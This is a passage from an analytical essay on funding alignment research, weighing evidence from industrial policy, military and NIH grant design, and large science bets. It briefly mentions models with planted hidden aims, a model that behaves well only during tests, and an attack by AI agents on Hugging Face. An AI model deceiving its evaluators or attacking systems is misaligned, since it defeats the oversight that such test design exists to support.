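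Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing each year from 1967 to 1986. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973, so the other industries give a reasonable idea of what would have happened to the targeted ones without the drive. The military threat explains the timing, and Lane finds that lobbying by heavy industry did not drive the choice of sectors. The targeted industries were not obvious winners either. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a Korean steel mill after concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

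The drive made the targeted industries much bigger but, on this evidence, only somewhat more productive. Their output grew by more than 100% relative to other industries, or by about 80% in a second dataset that starts earlier but has less detail. Output per worker rose by over 15% relative to the others. In the 1980s, plants in the targeted industries produced between 0% and 6% more than other plants with the same labour and capital.

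Exports were a stricter test. Lane used a standard index that divides a product's share of Korean exports by its share of world exports. If ships made up 6% of Korea's exports and 2% of the world's, the index for ships would be 3, and anything above 1 counts as a comparative advantage. After 1973, targeted industries became 10 percentage points more likely than others to have a comparative advantage. But the gains built up slowly and appeared in full only after the drive had ended. A funder who judged the policy by exports after three years might well have cancelled it.

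Industries that bought the targeted goods also grew, and their exports later improved. Suppliers to the targeted industries gained little, perhaps because the planners had chosen industries near the start of the supply chain.

Lane did not measure what the drive cost or whether the Korean economy came out ahead overall. In a shorter summary of their review, Juhász and colleagues cite one study that estimates considerable long-run welfare gains and another that suggests the drive may have increased the misallocation of capital and labour. In the full review, they call the drive "almost certainly exceptionally effective" and contrast it with the findings of a study of steel policies across many countries, in which support for steel in developing countries hurt the exports of industries that use it.

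### Mixed results from China

China's government has subsidised so many firms that researchers can compare different ways of giving out the money. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) uses data on all of the country's medium-sized and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. For each industry in each city, it measures how concentrated the subsidies were by squaring each firm's share of the money and adding up the results. The measure is 1 if one firm gets everything and 0.1 if ten firms share equally. The calculation for each firm leaves out that firm's own subsidy, because a successful firm might simply be good at attracting grants.

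Productivity was about 3.9 percentage points higher where subsidies were perfectly spread out than where one firm received them all. The difference was 8.6 to 10.3 points for tax holidays and 5.7 to 8.5 for cheap loans. These figures compare two extremes, so a realistic change in policy would have a smaller effect. Giving more weight to younger firms roughly tripled the estimate for subsidies, while giving more weight to large firms didn't improve it.

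Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model of two strong firms that would rather make different products than compete. A subsidy open to both can bring them into the same market, where each has to innovate to stay ahead of the other. A subsidy for only one of them doesn't have this effect.

Juhász and colleagues cite the paper for a slightly different finding, that subsidies do more good when they go to industries that are already competitive. The paper's main results support this for tax holidays, but for subsidies the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for spreading subsidies across firms is therefore much stronger than the evidence for choosing competitive industries.

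Later results from China are worse. *Picking Winners* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) studied listed companies from 2007 to 2018. Less productive companies tended to receive more money, and subsidies appeared to slow productivity growth afterwards. Even subsidies meant for research, innovation or better equipment had no positive effect on productivity. Employment did rise slightly, at least for a while. A summary on VoxChina suggests that political and social aims may have outweighed efficiency.

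The study is largely descriptive, and it covers only direct subsidies, one of the government's many tools. Struggling companies might have fallen further behind anyway, a problem the older research also had. Still, if officials had been good at finding innovative companies, the data should show some gain among those that received money labelled for innovation.

Subsidies can also hurt the firms that don't receive them. Görg and co-authors found that unsubsidised Chinese firms usually lost productivity growth when other firms in their cluster received support, and that this loss tended to outweigh the direct effects on the recipients. In Korea, by contrast, Lane found no sign that the drive had taken investment away from other industries. Evaluating only the recipients can therefore miss a large part of a subsidy's effect.

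The two main studies of Chinese subsidies partly disagree. The earlier one, using data from 1998–2007, found that firms were about 1% more productive when they received a subsidy, while the later one found harm. They cover different periods and companies, and the earlier study was mainly about how to divide the money. A cautious reading is that the typical Chinese subsidy did little for productivity, and that concentrating the money on a few firms made it less useful.

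For an alignment funder, the nearest equivalent is to divide its interpretability money among several teams. The analogy is limited because two companies in one market push each other to cut costs, but two research teams on one problem may run the same experiments, which is the duplication that Hopenhayn and Squintani warned about.

### Failed projects and whole portfolios

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, is the classic American account of capture. It examines large federal technology programmes, including the space shuttle, a supersonic airliner and the Clinch River breeder reactor, and argues that the government's worst problem came after it had chosen what to fund. By the time a programme's economic case had collapsed, it was paying contractors and workers in many congressional districts, whose representatives voted to keep it going. Congress eventually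 cancelled the airliner and the reactor, but a failing programme could keep its funding for years.

The Department of Energy's loan programme is a more recent example that both sides use. The department guaranteed a loan to Solyndra, a solar cell maker that went bankrupt. It also gave similar backing to Tesla, and Juhász and colleagues credit that support with keeping the carmaker alive. They also note that the government went on supporting Solyndra long after it was clear the company would never be viable. Choosing Solyndra may have been a reasonable bet that failed, but continuing to fund it was the kind of mistake Cohen and Noll described.

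A single bankruptcy is weak evidence about the quality of a whole portfolio. Suppose a funder makes ten independent bets of £8 million each. Each has a 20% chance of producing something worth £80 million, and otherwise produces nothing. The expected value is £160 million, twice the cost, yet eight of the ten bets will typically fail. If the chance of success were 10%, the portfolio would just break even in expectation, and nine would typically fail. A journalist who looks into one project at random would therefore find a failure 80% of the time in the excellent portfolio and 90% of the time in the mediocre one.

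A single success isn't enough to judge the loan programme either. That would require the losses across all its loans and an estimate of which borrowers would have found the money elsewhere. Tesla's later profits don't offset the department's loss on Solyndra, because a lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however well the borrower does. The case for the programme has to rest on wider benefits, such as electric cars arriving sooner. Fundación Chile, a foundation that sets up new businesses, had a more direct return. Four of its projects, the most successful of them in salmon, reportedly paid for all the others.

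Failures can also be useful to others. When France mechanised its cotton spinning, many of the first mills arranged their factory floors badly and ran the new machines very inefficiently. Later mills copied the layouts that worked. An auditor who judged the policy by the first mills would have called it a failure, even though later mills had learned from them. Well-documented failures in alignment research could help later researchers in the same way.

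### What carries over to alignment

South Korea could judge its industries by their exports, which officials couldn't easily fake. Foreign customers had no reason to buy poor steel to please the government in Seoul, so weak exports would have exposed a failing industry. North American shipbuilding shows why such a test matters. In the late nineteenth century, yards with more protection from British competition appeared to progress by switching from wood to metal, but there is little evidence that they ever became competitive in world markets.

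Alignment has many measures that resemble the switch to metal ships, but none that does the job of exports. A funder can count papers, citations, new researchers and benchmark scores, but all of these may rise without anyone getting closer to controlling a much stronger system.

Adoption by frontier labs is perhaps the nearest substitute for export sales. If a lab spends its own money and engineers' time on a method, the method is probably usable. But while foreign buyers and the Korean government both wanted good steel at a low price, labs mainly want methods that improve their products, so few might adopt a technique that uncovers awkward facts about their best models.

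A funder can also use tests with hidden answers, hiring one group to train an unwanted aim into a model and another to find it. A good result is only indirect evidence about future systems, but a bad one is already useful. If an interpretability method can't find a crude planted aim in a small model, it probably won't find a subtle one in a large model. The funder can therefore drop some losers even though it can't yet recognise winners. An early failure doesn't always justify dropping a method, though. Debate between models, for instance, may need debaters more capable than today's before it works at all, and Korea's exports show that some good bets take time to produce results.

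Korean planners also studied how Japan had industrialised and borrowed parts of its economic plan for 1958 to 1968, so they were choosing among industries that a similar country had already built. Alignment funders have no such example to copy, because nobody has aligned a system far more capable than people. Korea's record is good evidence that a determined government can help a country catch up, but much weaker evidence that officials can choose well at the frontier of knowledge.

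American research during the Second World War comes closer. The government chose technologies such as radar and mass-produced penicillin, and the places that received the money produced more inventions for decades. But the whole long-run effect came from the 5% of places that had been the most innovative in 1930. That favours building on strong existing teams, although Soviet science towns built from scratch in thinly populated areas also had lasting effects. Juhász and colleagues warn that such programmes might work less well when people aren't making emergency efforts.

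South Korea's way of preventing capture by lobbyists is even harder to copy. The country was an autocracy that expected an invasion, so its leaders had both the power to ignore lobbyists and a strong reason to do so. A democratic government or a charity needs other protections.

### Whether alignment could become cheap like solar power

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, offers a more hopeful comparison in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, a post from early 2025. For decades people dismissed clean power as an expensive luxury. Then the price of solar fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and many buyers now choose it because it is cheap. AE Studio argues that alignment could follow the same path, with methods that look like a burden today becoming standard once they make AI systems more reliable and useful.

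The main example in AE Studio's post is human feedback, which labs adopted because it improved their products. The post also lists ten papers in which techniques inspired by safety improved performance, such as a small model that corrects a larger one's answers. It proposes that governments support early adopters of alignment methods with grants, computing credits or preference in public contracts, much as they supported early producers of solar power. AE Studio has an interest in this conclusion because it wants more funding for the kind of neglected research it does, but the comparison deserves a proper test.

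Research produced working solar cells, but much of the later fall in price came from making them in enormous numbers. Factories made nearly the same product repeatedly, and engineers and suppliers learned to save a little more each time. Larger plants also spread their fixed costs over more panels. Governments helped by guaranteeing a good price for solar electricity, which gave manufacturers more customers. All of this depended on the fact that anyone with a meter can check how much electricity a panel produces, which made the price per watt a fair measure of progress.

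Companies repeatedly do some kinds of alignment work, such as collecting ratings of answers, running standard safety tests and monitoring what AI agents do. Better software and more automation should make each round cheaper, and a large guaranteed customer could speed that up. Lower prices would matter because a lab that can check a model for £10,000 will do it more often than one that has to spend £1 million.

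Volume makes a known alignment method cheaper, but it doesn't solve the central problem of finding out whether the method works on a stronger system. Running a flawed test a million times won't reveal a model that behaves well only during tests. Alignment methods also have to work on a more capable model every few months, a problem solar panels don't have because sunlight stays the same from year to year. Human feedback has this weakness too, since it corrects faults that raters can see but may do little about the ones they can't. AE Studio concedes that the techniques it lists are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems".

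The case for public money is weaker for methods that already improve labs' products, because labs will probably pay for those themselves. Solar power suggests an exception, since it needed years of support before it could compete. A comparable alignment method would be too expensive for labs now but would become cheaper as they used it many times. Tools for monitoring large numbers of AI agents might qualify, but a new theory of how training shapes a model's aims would not, because researchers would only have to work it out once.

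A reader of the post also worried that AI companies could present ordinary capabilities work as safety work to collect the subsidy. Governments could partly prevent this kind of abuse with solar subsidies by paying for each unit of electricity metered. A computing credit for companies that adopt "best-in-class alignment methods" would instead pay companies based on how they describe their work. Before subsidising adoption, a funder would need a test that the method can fail and that someone outside the company runs. Where no such test exists, the money would do more good paying researchers to develop one.

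## Choosing between open calls and named research topics

Once the £80 million funder knows which work the market will leave undone, it has to write a call for proposals, and the wording strongly affects who applies. In an open call, applicants propose their own topics within a broad field such as alignment. With a named topic, the funder asks for something specific, such as a tool that traces a coding model's mistakes back to its training data. Many calls fall between the two. Some list priorities but accept other ideas, and some name a goal but no method.

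Naming a topic is picking winners on a small scale, so the information and capture objections apply here too. But an open call won't necessarily produce better topics, because applicants tend to crowd into popular problems.

### Open and named topics at the US Air Force

The closest evidence comes from the US Air Force, which ran both kinds of call side by side. Its grant programme for small firms had traditionally asked for very specific things, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open topics, which let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied to either kind between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant before.

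Evaluators choose the firms they think best, and good firms tend to do well with or without a grant, so comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading. Howell and colleagues therefore concentrated on firms close to the cutoff for an award. Evaluators score each proposal independently, and the highest totals win until the money runs out. If the budget covers ten awards, the firms ranked tenth and eleventh are probably about equally good, but only the tenth gets a grant. If firms just above the cutoff later do much better than firms just below it, across many competitions, the grant is the likely reason. An evaluator couldn't easily push a favourite over the cutoff, because the others scored separately and the budget determined where it fell. Firms on either side also had similar records of patents and contracts before the award.

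The table gives the effect of winning, compared with narrowly losing in the same kind of competition.

| Later outcome for the firm | Winning an open topic | Winning a named topic |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | up 11.4 percentage points | no clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | up 12 points | no clear effect |
| Any patent | up 8.9 points | possibly down |
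| Patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | up 7 points | no clear effect |
| Further grants from the same kind of programme | no clear effect | up, on weak evidence |

These are large effects for small grants. Only about 17% of the firms went on to win a military contract outside the programme, so 11.4 points is a big change, although the margin of error is wide. An open award was worth about $50,000 for three months' work, while a named one was worth $150,000 over nine months. Named awards seemed only to help firms win more grants. Officials had long worried about this, because some firms rely on such grants and never sell the military anything.

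Open topics attracted different firms, so the call might have worked just by finding better ones. Nearly 10% of applicants to open topics already had venture capital, compared with about 2% of applicants to named topics. But allowing for firms' age, size and technology barely changed the results, and the gains in contracts and original patents came from older firms, not start-ups. Howell and colleagues also looked at 507 firms that had applied for a named topic and later for an open one. Among these firms, winning the open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points, though the effect on venture capital was less clear.

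Comparing the named topics with one another is more useful to a funder, since it suggests that openness is a matter of degree. Howell and colleagues measured how varied the proposals in each topic were, reasoning that a loosely worded topic draws a wider range of ideas. Winning an award in the third of topics with the most varied proposals did more for the number and quality of a firm's later patents than winning in the other topics, where an award seemed to reduce patenting. The US Department of Energy gives similar grants for much broader topics, such as solar hardware and software, and an earlier study by Howell found that those grants helped firms. A funder that feels it must name topics can probably get part of the benefit of openness by wording them loosely.

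### From start-ups to alignment research

A funder can learn more about firms and customers than about research from the Air Force outcomes. Venture capital shows that investors expect a firm to grow. A patent shows that somebody has made something new and hopes to profit from it. A military contract is the closest to evidence of use, but Howell and colleagues could match contracts only to firms, so a contract may not involve the technology that the grant paid for. The immediate product of an award was only a report of the firm's findings. The open topics may have been better at introducing firms to a customer than at producing knowledge, although the rise in original patents suggests they did some of both.

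Howell and colleagues explain the results in a similar way. Many firms were already developing something for private buyers, the open call let them show the military a use it hadn't thought of, and the prospect of large contracts then attracted investors. The arms company Anduril won its first federal contract through an open topic in 2019 and had collected at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Alignment research has no such customer. A learning theorist who wins £300,000 can't use the award to get a £5 million order from the Ministry of Defence, so an open call might do much less for alignment research than it did for the Air Force.

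The researchers' ties to the military also matter. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell held an unpaid post at the Department of Defense to carry out the research. But comparing applicants just above and below the award cutoff leaves fairly little room for wishful thinking, and anyone can rerun the published code.

The reason the open topics worked applies to alignment funding better than the size of their effects does. Firms knew things about their technology that the Air Force didn't, and detailed specifications kept that knowledge out of their proposals. Alignment funders are often in the same position as the Air Force, particularly when the useful idea comes from a discipline none of their staff have studied.

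### What it costs to move scientists

A named topic has to attract people who would otherwise work on something else. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated the cost of this at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a very large funder of medical research. Scientists can propose almost anything through the NIH's open calls, but it also reserves money for named topics. Myers compared the wording of the calls for named topics with scientists' earlier publications to estimate how much each scientist's research would have to change.

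Scientists mostly applied for topics close to their existing work, and money mattered much less. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic affected the decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

A funder would have to offer about four times as much expected money to shift a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier draft that put this at an extra $1 million a year. The shift is small enough that an outsider might not notice it. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine, also in monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away would be to test a vaccine for the monkey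 relative of HIV, again in monkeys.

A funder can offer applicants four times the expected money without making its grants four times as large, because expected money is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If an open call funds 7% of its applicants, a named call with grants of the same size offers four times the expected money when it funds 28%. The NIH's named topics offered both larger grants and better odds, according to *The Economics of Science* (Myers 2023), a lecture on this research. The drawback of better odds is that the funder has fewer candidates to choose from per grant.

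Even so, named topics were reasonable value for the NIH. The winners kept working in their new areas, and the grants produced at least as many publications as open ones did. The earlier draft found the two channels' costs and benefits about equal. The published version is a little more favourable to named topics, because the scientists who pursued them seemed more productive, which may more than cover the extra cost. Myers limits this conclusion to named topics on the scale at which the NIH used them.

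This seems to conflict with the Air Force results, but the two agencies meant different things by naming a topic. The Air Force often described a product, while the NIH usually described an area and let scientists design the work. For example, when Congress asked for Zika research during the 2016–2017 outbreak, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against many pathogens. NIH staff also told Myers that they used named topics to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Open calls are weakest in those areas. The measured outcomes also differ, and publications are easier to produce than military contracts.

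For alignment, Myers's fourfold figure is best treated as a warning that redirecting researchers can be expensive, rather than as an estimate of the cost. A biologist who changes topics may have to replace laboratory equipment that costs over $100,000, while an alignment researcher can often reuse the same code and chips. Specialised knowledge and a liking for a particular kind of problem are harder to replace. Moving from cryptography into alignment also looks like a far bigger change than moving from one monkey vaccine to another, and Myers's estimate doesn't cover changes that large.

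### If the funder names the wrong topic

A funder that names the wrong topic may still fund useful work, because research often has uses in other areas. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happens with NIH grants by linking the grants to the papers they funded, and those papers to patents that companies obtained between 1980 and 2012.

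The NIH might give more money to areas that are about to advance quickly anyway, so Azoulay and colleagues looked for funding that depended on luck. Each NIH institute covers a group of diseases and funds applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. In some years, a research area such as cell signalling in cancer happens to have more applications just above the cutoff than just below it, so it receives extra money that has little to do with its promise. An extra $10 million of this kind led to about 2.7 more company patents.

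Much of the benefit went to other diseases. The same $10 million produced about 1.4 patents for the intended disease area and about 2.2 for others. Azoulay and colleagues estimated these figures separately, so they don't add up to 2.7, and the 1.4 is rather uncertain. It is safer to say that around half or more of the patents fell outside the intended area. One reason is that different diseases share the same biology. A cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos, and the results might help researchers studying ageing or tissue regrowth.

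If alignment research spread its benefits in the same way, a funder who chose the wrong topic would lose less than it first appears. Suppose a £10 million programme on a good topic yields research worth £10 million within that topic and another £10 million elsewhere. If the topic proves to be a dead end, the funder loses the first £10 million of value but may keep some or all of the second. A correct choice is also less valuable, because half the return comes from work that the funder didn't ask for. Both effects weaken the case for spending months on the exact wording of a topic.

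A study by Myers and Lanahan of the Department of Energy's grants to small firms suggests that spillovers remain large even when topics are narrower than the NIH's, which left scientists plenty of freedom within a disease. The department asked for particular technologies, but Myers reports that only 37% of the resulting patents were in the fields closest to the request, while 40% were at a medium distance and 23% were far away. Most of the patents also belonged to people other than the grant recipients.

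Alignment probably has spillovers of this kind, since a tool that interpretability researchers build to inspect models may also help people who design evaluations. The benefits are probably smaller than in medicine, for two reasons. Neighbouring research directions may rest on the same assumption, and if it is wrong, they fail together and the spillover is of little use. And some alignment results would mainly help labs build stronger models, whereas a cancer grant that helps treat diabetes is nearly always beneficial.

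### The Alignment Project and AI Forge

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, falls between an open call and a named topic. *Our priority research areas* defines the project's scope with two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It then lists many narrower questions, sorted by discipline and ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical. Applicants could ignore the list if their work addressed either of the two main questions, and the institute also pointed them to lists from other organisations.

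AI Forge is more prescriptive. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed it with the National Science Foundation and a federal centre for AI standards. The first edition of DARPA's *AI Forge* report set out five challenges in each of three areas: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working while somebody attacks it). The list came from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA planned to revise it every six months.

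| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | researchers in any discipline, from many countries | American universities |
| Size of grant | £50,000 to £1 million | $750,000 to $3 million or more (from about £560,000) |
| Steps | short application, shortlist, full proposal, expert review, moderation board | statement of capabilities, abstract, Pitch Day |
| Help beyond money | computing power, an expert to discuss the work with | computing power and access to frontier models |
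| Latest state | closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 | second list of challenges out, with a new schedule due on 23 October 2026 |

The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 after assessing each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely practical use and the quality of the team. They helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before the final review. Sixty projects shared £27 million, an average of £450,000 each.

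The range of projects is the best argument for the broad call. One team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what changes when a system can deliberately forget things. A group at Stanford is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable by changing the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. A committee of alignment specialists probably would not have named either topic in advance. So far the numbers measure only interest in the call, not whether the projects will succeed.

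Broad calls use up a lot of researchers' time, because most applicants fail. The Alignment Project reduced this waste by asking only shortlisted applicants for full proposals. If a short application takes three working days and a full proposal another fifteen, the round took applicants about 3,900 days. If all 800 applicants had written both, it would have taken 14,400. The priority list may also have tilted the round slightly toward areas that the institute's own staff and collaborators had worked on. The institute admits that it gave more detail on those areas, and detailed questions are easier to answer than vague ones.

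The UK AI Security Institute originally said that applications would reopen for a second round in summer 2026. By August, its *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute still expects to run other academic grants. A mathematician who spent the spring preparing a proposal for the summer round would have been unable to submit it. An open call relies on outsiders who put work into a new field before they have funding, and they will do so less readily if rounds are unpredictable.

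DARPA began AI Forge by asking universities what they could do. In *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, Marge (2026), who manages the programme at DARPA, invited one response from each university by 22 June. DARPA received nearly 130. The next steps are abstracts and a Pitch Day, and a forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose and manage projects of up to a year. Asking first lets DARPA learn what universities can offer before it commits money, which deals with part of the information problem. It helps an unusual researcher less if their university leaves their idea out of its single response.

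Most of the AI Forge challenges resemble the NIH's loosely named topics more than the Air Force's silver paint. In one, applicants must come up with their own method for finding the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, when investigators can't see inside the model. But a named topic can rest on a contestable belief. One challenge in the robustness thrust concerns systems that keep learning from new data while in use, and DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A researcher who thinks such systems shouldn't be used has no obvious place to apply.

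The second list shows how quickly named topics can change. The programme now has four thrusts and nine challenges, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The question of how people can check scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise has moved from interpretability to the new thrust, AI assurance. Frequent revision is a sensible way to reduce the risk of naming the wrong topic, especially when AI is advancing so fast, but Myers found that scientists are expensive to move to new topics. A university that hires people for one of fifteen challenges may find half a year later that the challenge has merged with another or disappeared.

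### When to name the topic

Naming a topic makes the most sense when the funder knows something that applicants don't. The Air Force had little idea what start-ups could do for it, so it gained by letting them explain. An intelligence agency that plans to use AI knows its own requirements far better than a university does, so AI Forge has a good reason to name problems. The AI Security Institute is somewhere in between. Its testers may see failures that outsiders haven't heard about, so it can describe problems with some authority, but it has no similar advantage in knowing which branch of mathematics will solve them.

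The size of the field matters because a narrow topic needs enough competitors. The Air Force's named topics drew about 13 proposals each, from a large industry. If the 130 or so responses to AI Forge had been spread evenly over fifteen challenges, each would have had fewer than nine, although a university could address several at once. A narrow topic in learning theory might attract two proposals, both weak. Broad wording therefore generally suits a small field better. The exception is a direction almost nobody works on, where the funder has to name the topic and accept little competition at first.

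The difficulty of switching topics varies a lot within alignment. A named call can redirect experimental researchers fairly cheaply, but a pure mathematician might need years to move into interpretability. For people like that, it is cheaper to offer them alignment questions from their own field, as the Alignment Project did when it sorted its questions by discipline. A cryptographer has much less to learn before working on a question about cryptography than before working on interpretability. Since scientists tend to keep working on a topic after a grant has moved them to it, a funder should pay for a move only when the topic is likely to matter for longer than the grant lasts.

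On this evidence, the funder with £80 million should probably start with a broad call that puts questions to several disciplines, and hold some money back. It might spend £60 million on the broad call, then check which topics drew no good proposals. If one of them is how training shapes a model's aims, the funder can name that topic in the second year, describe the problem without prescribing a method, and tell likely applicants that one in three will be funded.

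## Backing one technical bet

The sixty projects in the Alignment Project received an average of £450,000 each. That pays for a few researchers for a couple of years, but not for work that needs a large team. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving instead committed $160 million (about £120 million) to a single nonprofit, Resolution, which was only weeks old. The £80 million funder could make a smaller bet of the same kind. Past bets on this scale often went badly when the funder committed to a method before anyone had shown that it worked. Large bets make more sense when the work can't be done on a smaller budget and its leaders can still change course.

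### Work that needs a minimum size

Some research is useless below a certain size. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, bounces lasers along four-kilometre tunnels to measure tiny distortions of space. Its first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. Engineers then made the detectors far more sensitive, and they picked up their first signal in September 2015. The National Science Foundation spent about $1.1 billion on the project. If it had divided the money among twenty universities, probably none of their detectors would have found anything.

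The physicists could estimate how faint the signals would be, and therefore how sensitive a detector they needed. Nobody can make a similar calculation for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so alignment researchers can't say how large a team they need. Their arguments for scale are weaker and mostly concern shared costs and faster exchange of ideas.

Security is one example of a shared cost. Resolution expects that labs may refuse to share their strongest unreleased models with outside groups that can't protect them. Suppose adequate protection costs £2 million a year, whatever the group's size. Four groups with £5 million a year each would spend £8 million of their combined £20 million on protection, leaving £12 million for research. A single group with £20 million would have £18 million left, or 50% more. But the saving is this large only if all four groups need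 the protection, and a theorist who works with a whiteboard and public models doesn't need it.

The other argument is that people in one building learn from each other faster. If separate organisations share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six exchanges. Resolution's founders give an example from their own work. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe how neural networks learn, might show when in training a developer can most easily change a model's behaviour. It wouldn't show what the new behaviour should be, but scalable oversight might. The argument is plausible, but separate groups can also talk every week, and people who share an office may develop the same blind spots.

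Funders can test whether a project needs its full budget by asking applicants what they would do with half the money. LIGO's builders would have had to say that half a detector was no use. If an alignment group describes a smaller version of the same plan, the full budget would help but isn't required.

### Three large bets on computing and the brain

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Japanese firms had mostly followed American and British designs, and the ministry wanted to lead. After three years of studies it settled on logic programming. In this approach, a programmer supplies facts and rules, such as "Ann is Bob's mother", "Bob is Cara's father" and "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer answers questions by drawing logical inferences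 from them. The ministry wanted machines that could make 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second by running many processors at once. A typical workstation made about 100,000.

The project cost a little under ¥57 billion (about $320 million). It produced five working machines, new programming languages and a generation of well-trained researchers, but it failed commercially. Ordinary processors improved so fast that off-the-shelf workstations overtook the special hardware. To make the languages run well on many processors, their designers had each step commit to one rule and discard the alternatives, so a program could miss an answer that followed from its own facts. A ministry committee later praised the project's contributions, but it had an obvious interest in doing so.

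The damage was limited because the project's annual budget was less than 1% of what the electronics and communications industry spent on research. Japanese companies kept developing other kinds of computer. A large bet in a small field is riskier because it may employ the people who would otherwise work on the alternatives.

The US Department of Defense started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 out of alarm at the Japanese project. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years on a plan built in layers. Better chips would lead to faster computers, which would run software that could see, understand speech and reason. The military would then use that software in a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. Each layer depended on the one below it being ready on time, and the reasoning software wasn't. Much of it consisted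 of rules programmers had collected from human experts, and it worked poorly in situations the rules didn't cover. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, who doubted that AI was about to advance rapidly, sharply cut funding for AI.

Some of the by-products were very successful. The work on driverless vehicles laid the foundations for later self-driving cars. Software for planning military transport helped the United States move troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA later said that the savings had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI. That is the agency's own estimate, but even a fraction of those savings would be a good return on a programme that missed its main goal.

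The European Union chose the Human Brain Project as a flagship in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led it, argued that brain research was producing masses of disconnected findings and that a computer simulation of the whole human brain would bring them together. Many of his colleagues thought this was premature, because so little was known about how neurons connect and work together. In 2014 the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience from its core, and hundreds of scientists threatened a boycott in an open letter. A mediation committee found that Markram sat on or chaired most of the bodies that ran the project and also sat on its advisory boards.

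The project then replaced its leadership and put more of its money into shared tools. It had cost about €600 million when it ended in 2023. It left a detailed brain atlas, a computing platform for neuroscientists, and computer models that doctors were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery, but no simulation of a human brain.

These three programmes are famous partly because they disappointed, so they can't show how often large bets fail. LIGO was also a large bet, and it led to a Nobel Prize. The difference seems to be what the funders knew at the start. LIGO's builders had a well-tested theory and working prototypes. The Japanese ministry, the Pentagon and the European Union each committed a decade to an idea that nobody had yet shown to work on a small scale.

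### Canada's small bet on neural networks

The best-known success in backing an unpopular direction cost very little. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, are the basis of today's AI, but for much of the 1990s and early 2000s most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped bring Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main advocates of neural networks, to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a programme, led by Hinton, that linked him with Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and others who still believed in the approach. The programme's budget was probably well under $1 million a year.

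In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. It got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with about 26% for the next-best team. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

CIFAR deserves some credit for foresight, since it backed Hinton when few others would and let his group decide what to work on. But it also supported programmes in many other fields, from cosmology to population health, which people outside those fields rarely mention. Other funders, including Bell Labs and the Gatsby charity, also supported neural network research, so the approach might have survived without CIFAR. The 2012 result also depended on a large set of labelled photographs and on graphics chips designed for video games, neither of which CIFAR had planned. Separating foresight from luck would require a list of all the unfashionable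 ideas that small funders supported in those years, including those that failed.

Coefficient Giving's stories about its early grants raise the same problem. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger says the early AI bets "have aged really well". One of them was Redwood Research, which OpenAI called in to help analyse an attack by AI agents on the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. These are real successes, but they show little about how many similar grants led nowhere.

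A funder can copy CIFAR without settling the question, because a small bet doesn't need much foresight to be worthwhile. Supporting an unpopular direction with £500,000 a year for ten years costs £5 million, about 6% of the £80 million. The difficulty is the long wait for results, since twenty-five years passed between Hinton's move to Toronto and the contest, and alignment researchers may have far less time.

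### Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution

Resolution's founders say they are starting large mainly because time is short. They include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment at the nonprofit Timaeus. Several founders came from the team that ran the Alignment Project, which had just funded sixty small projects. They now wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff in one organisation within two years.

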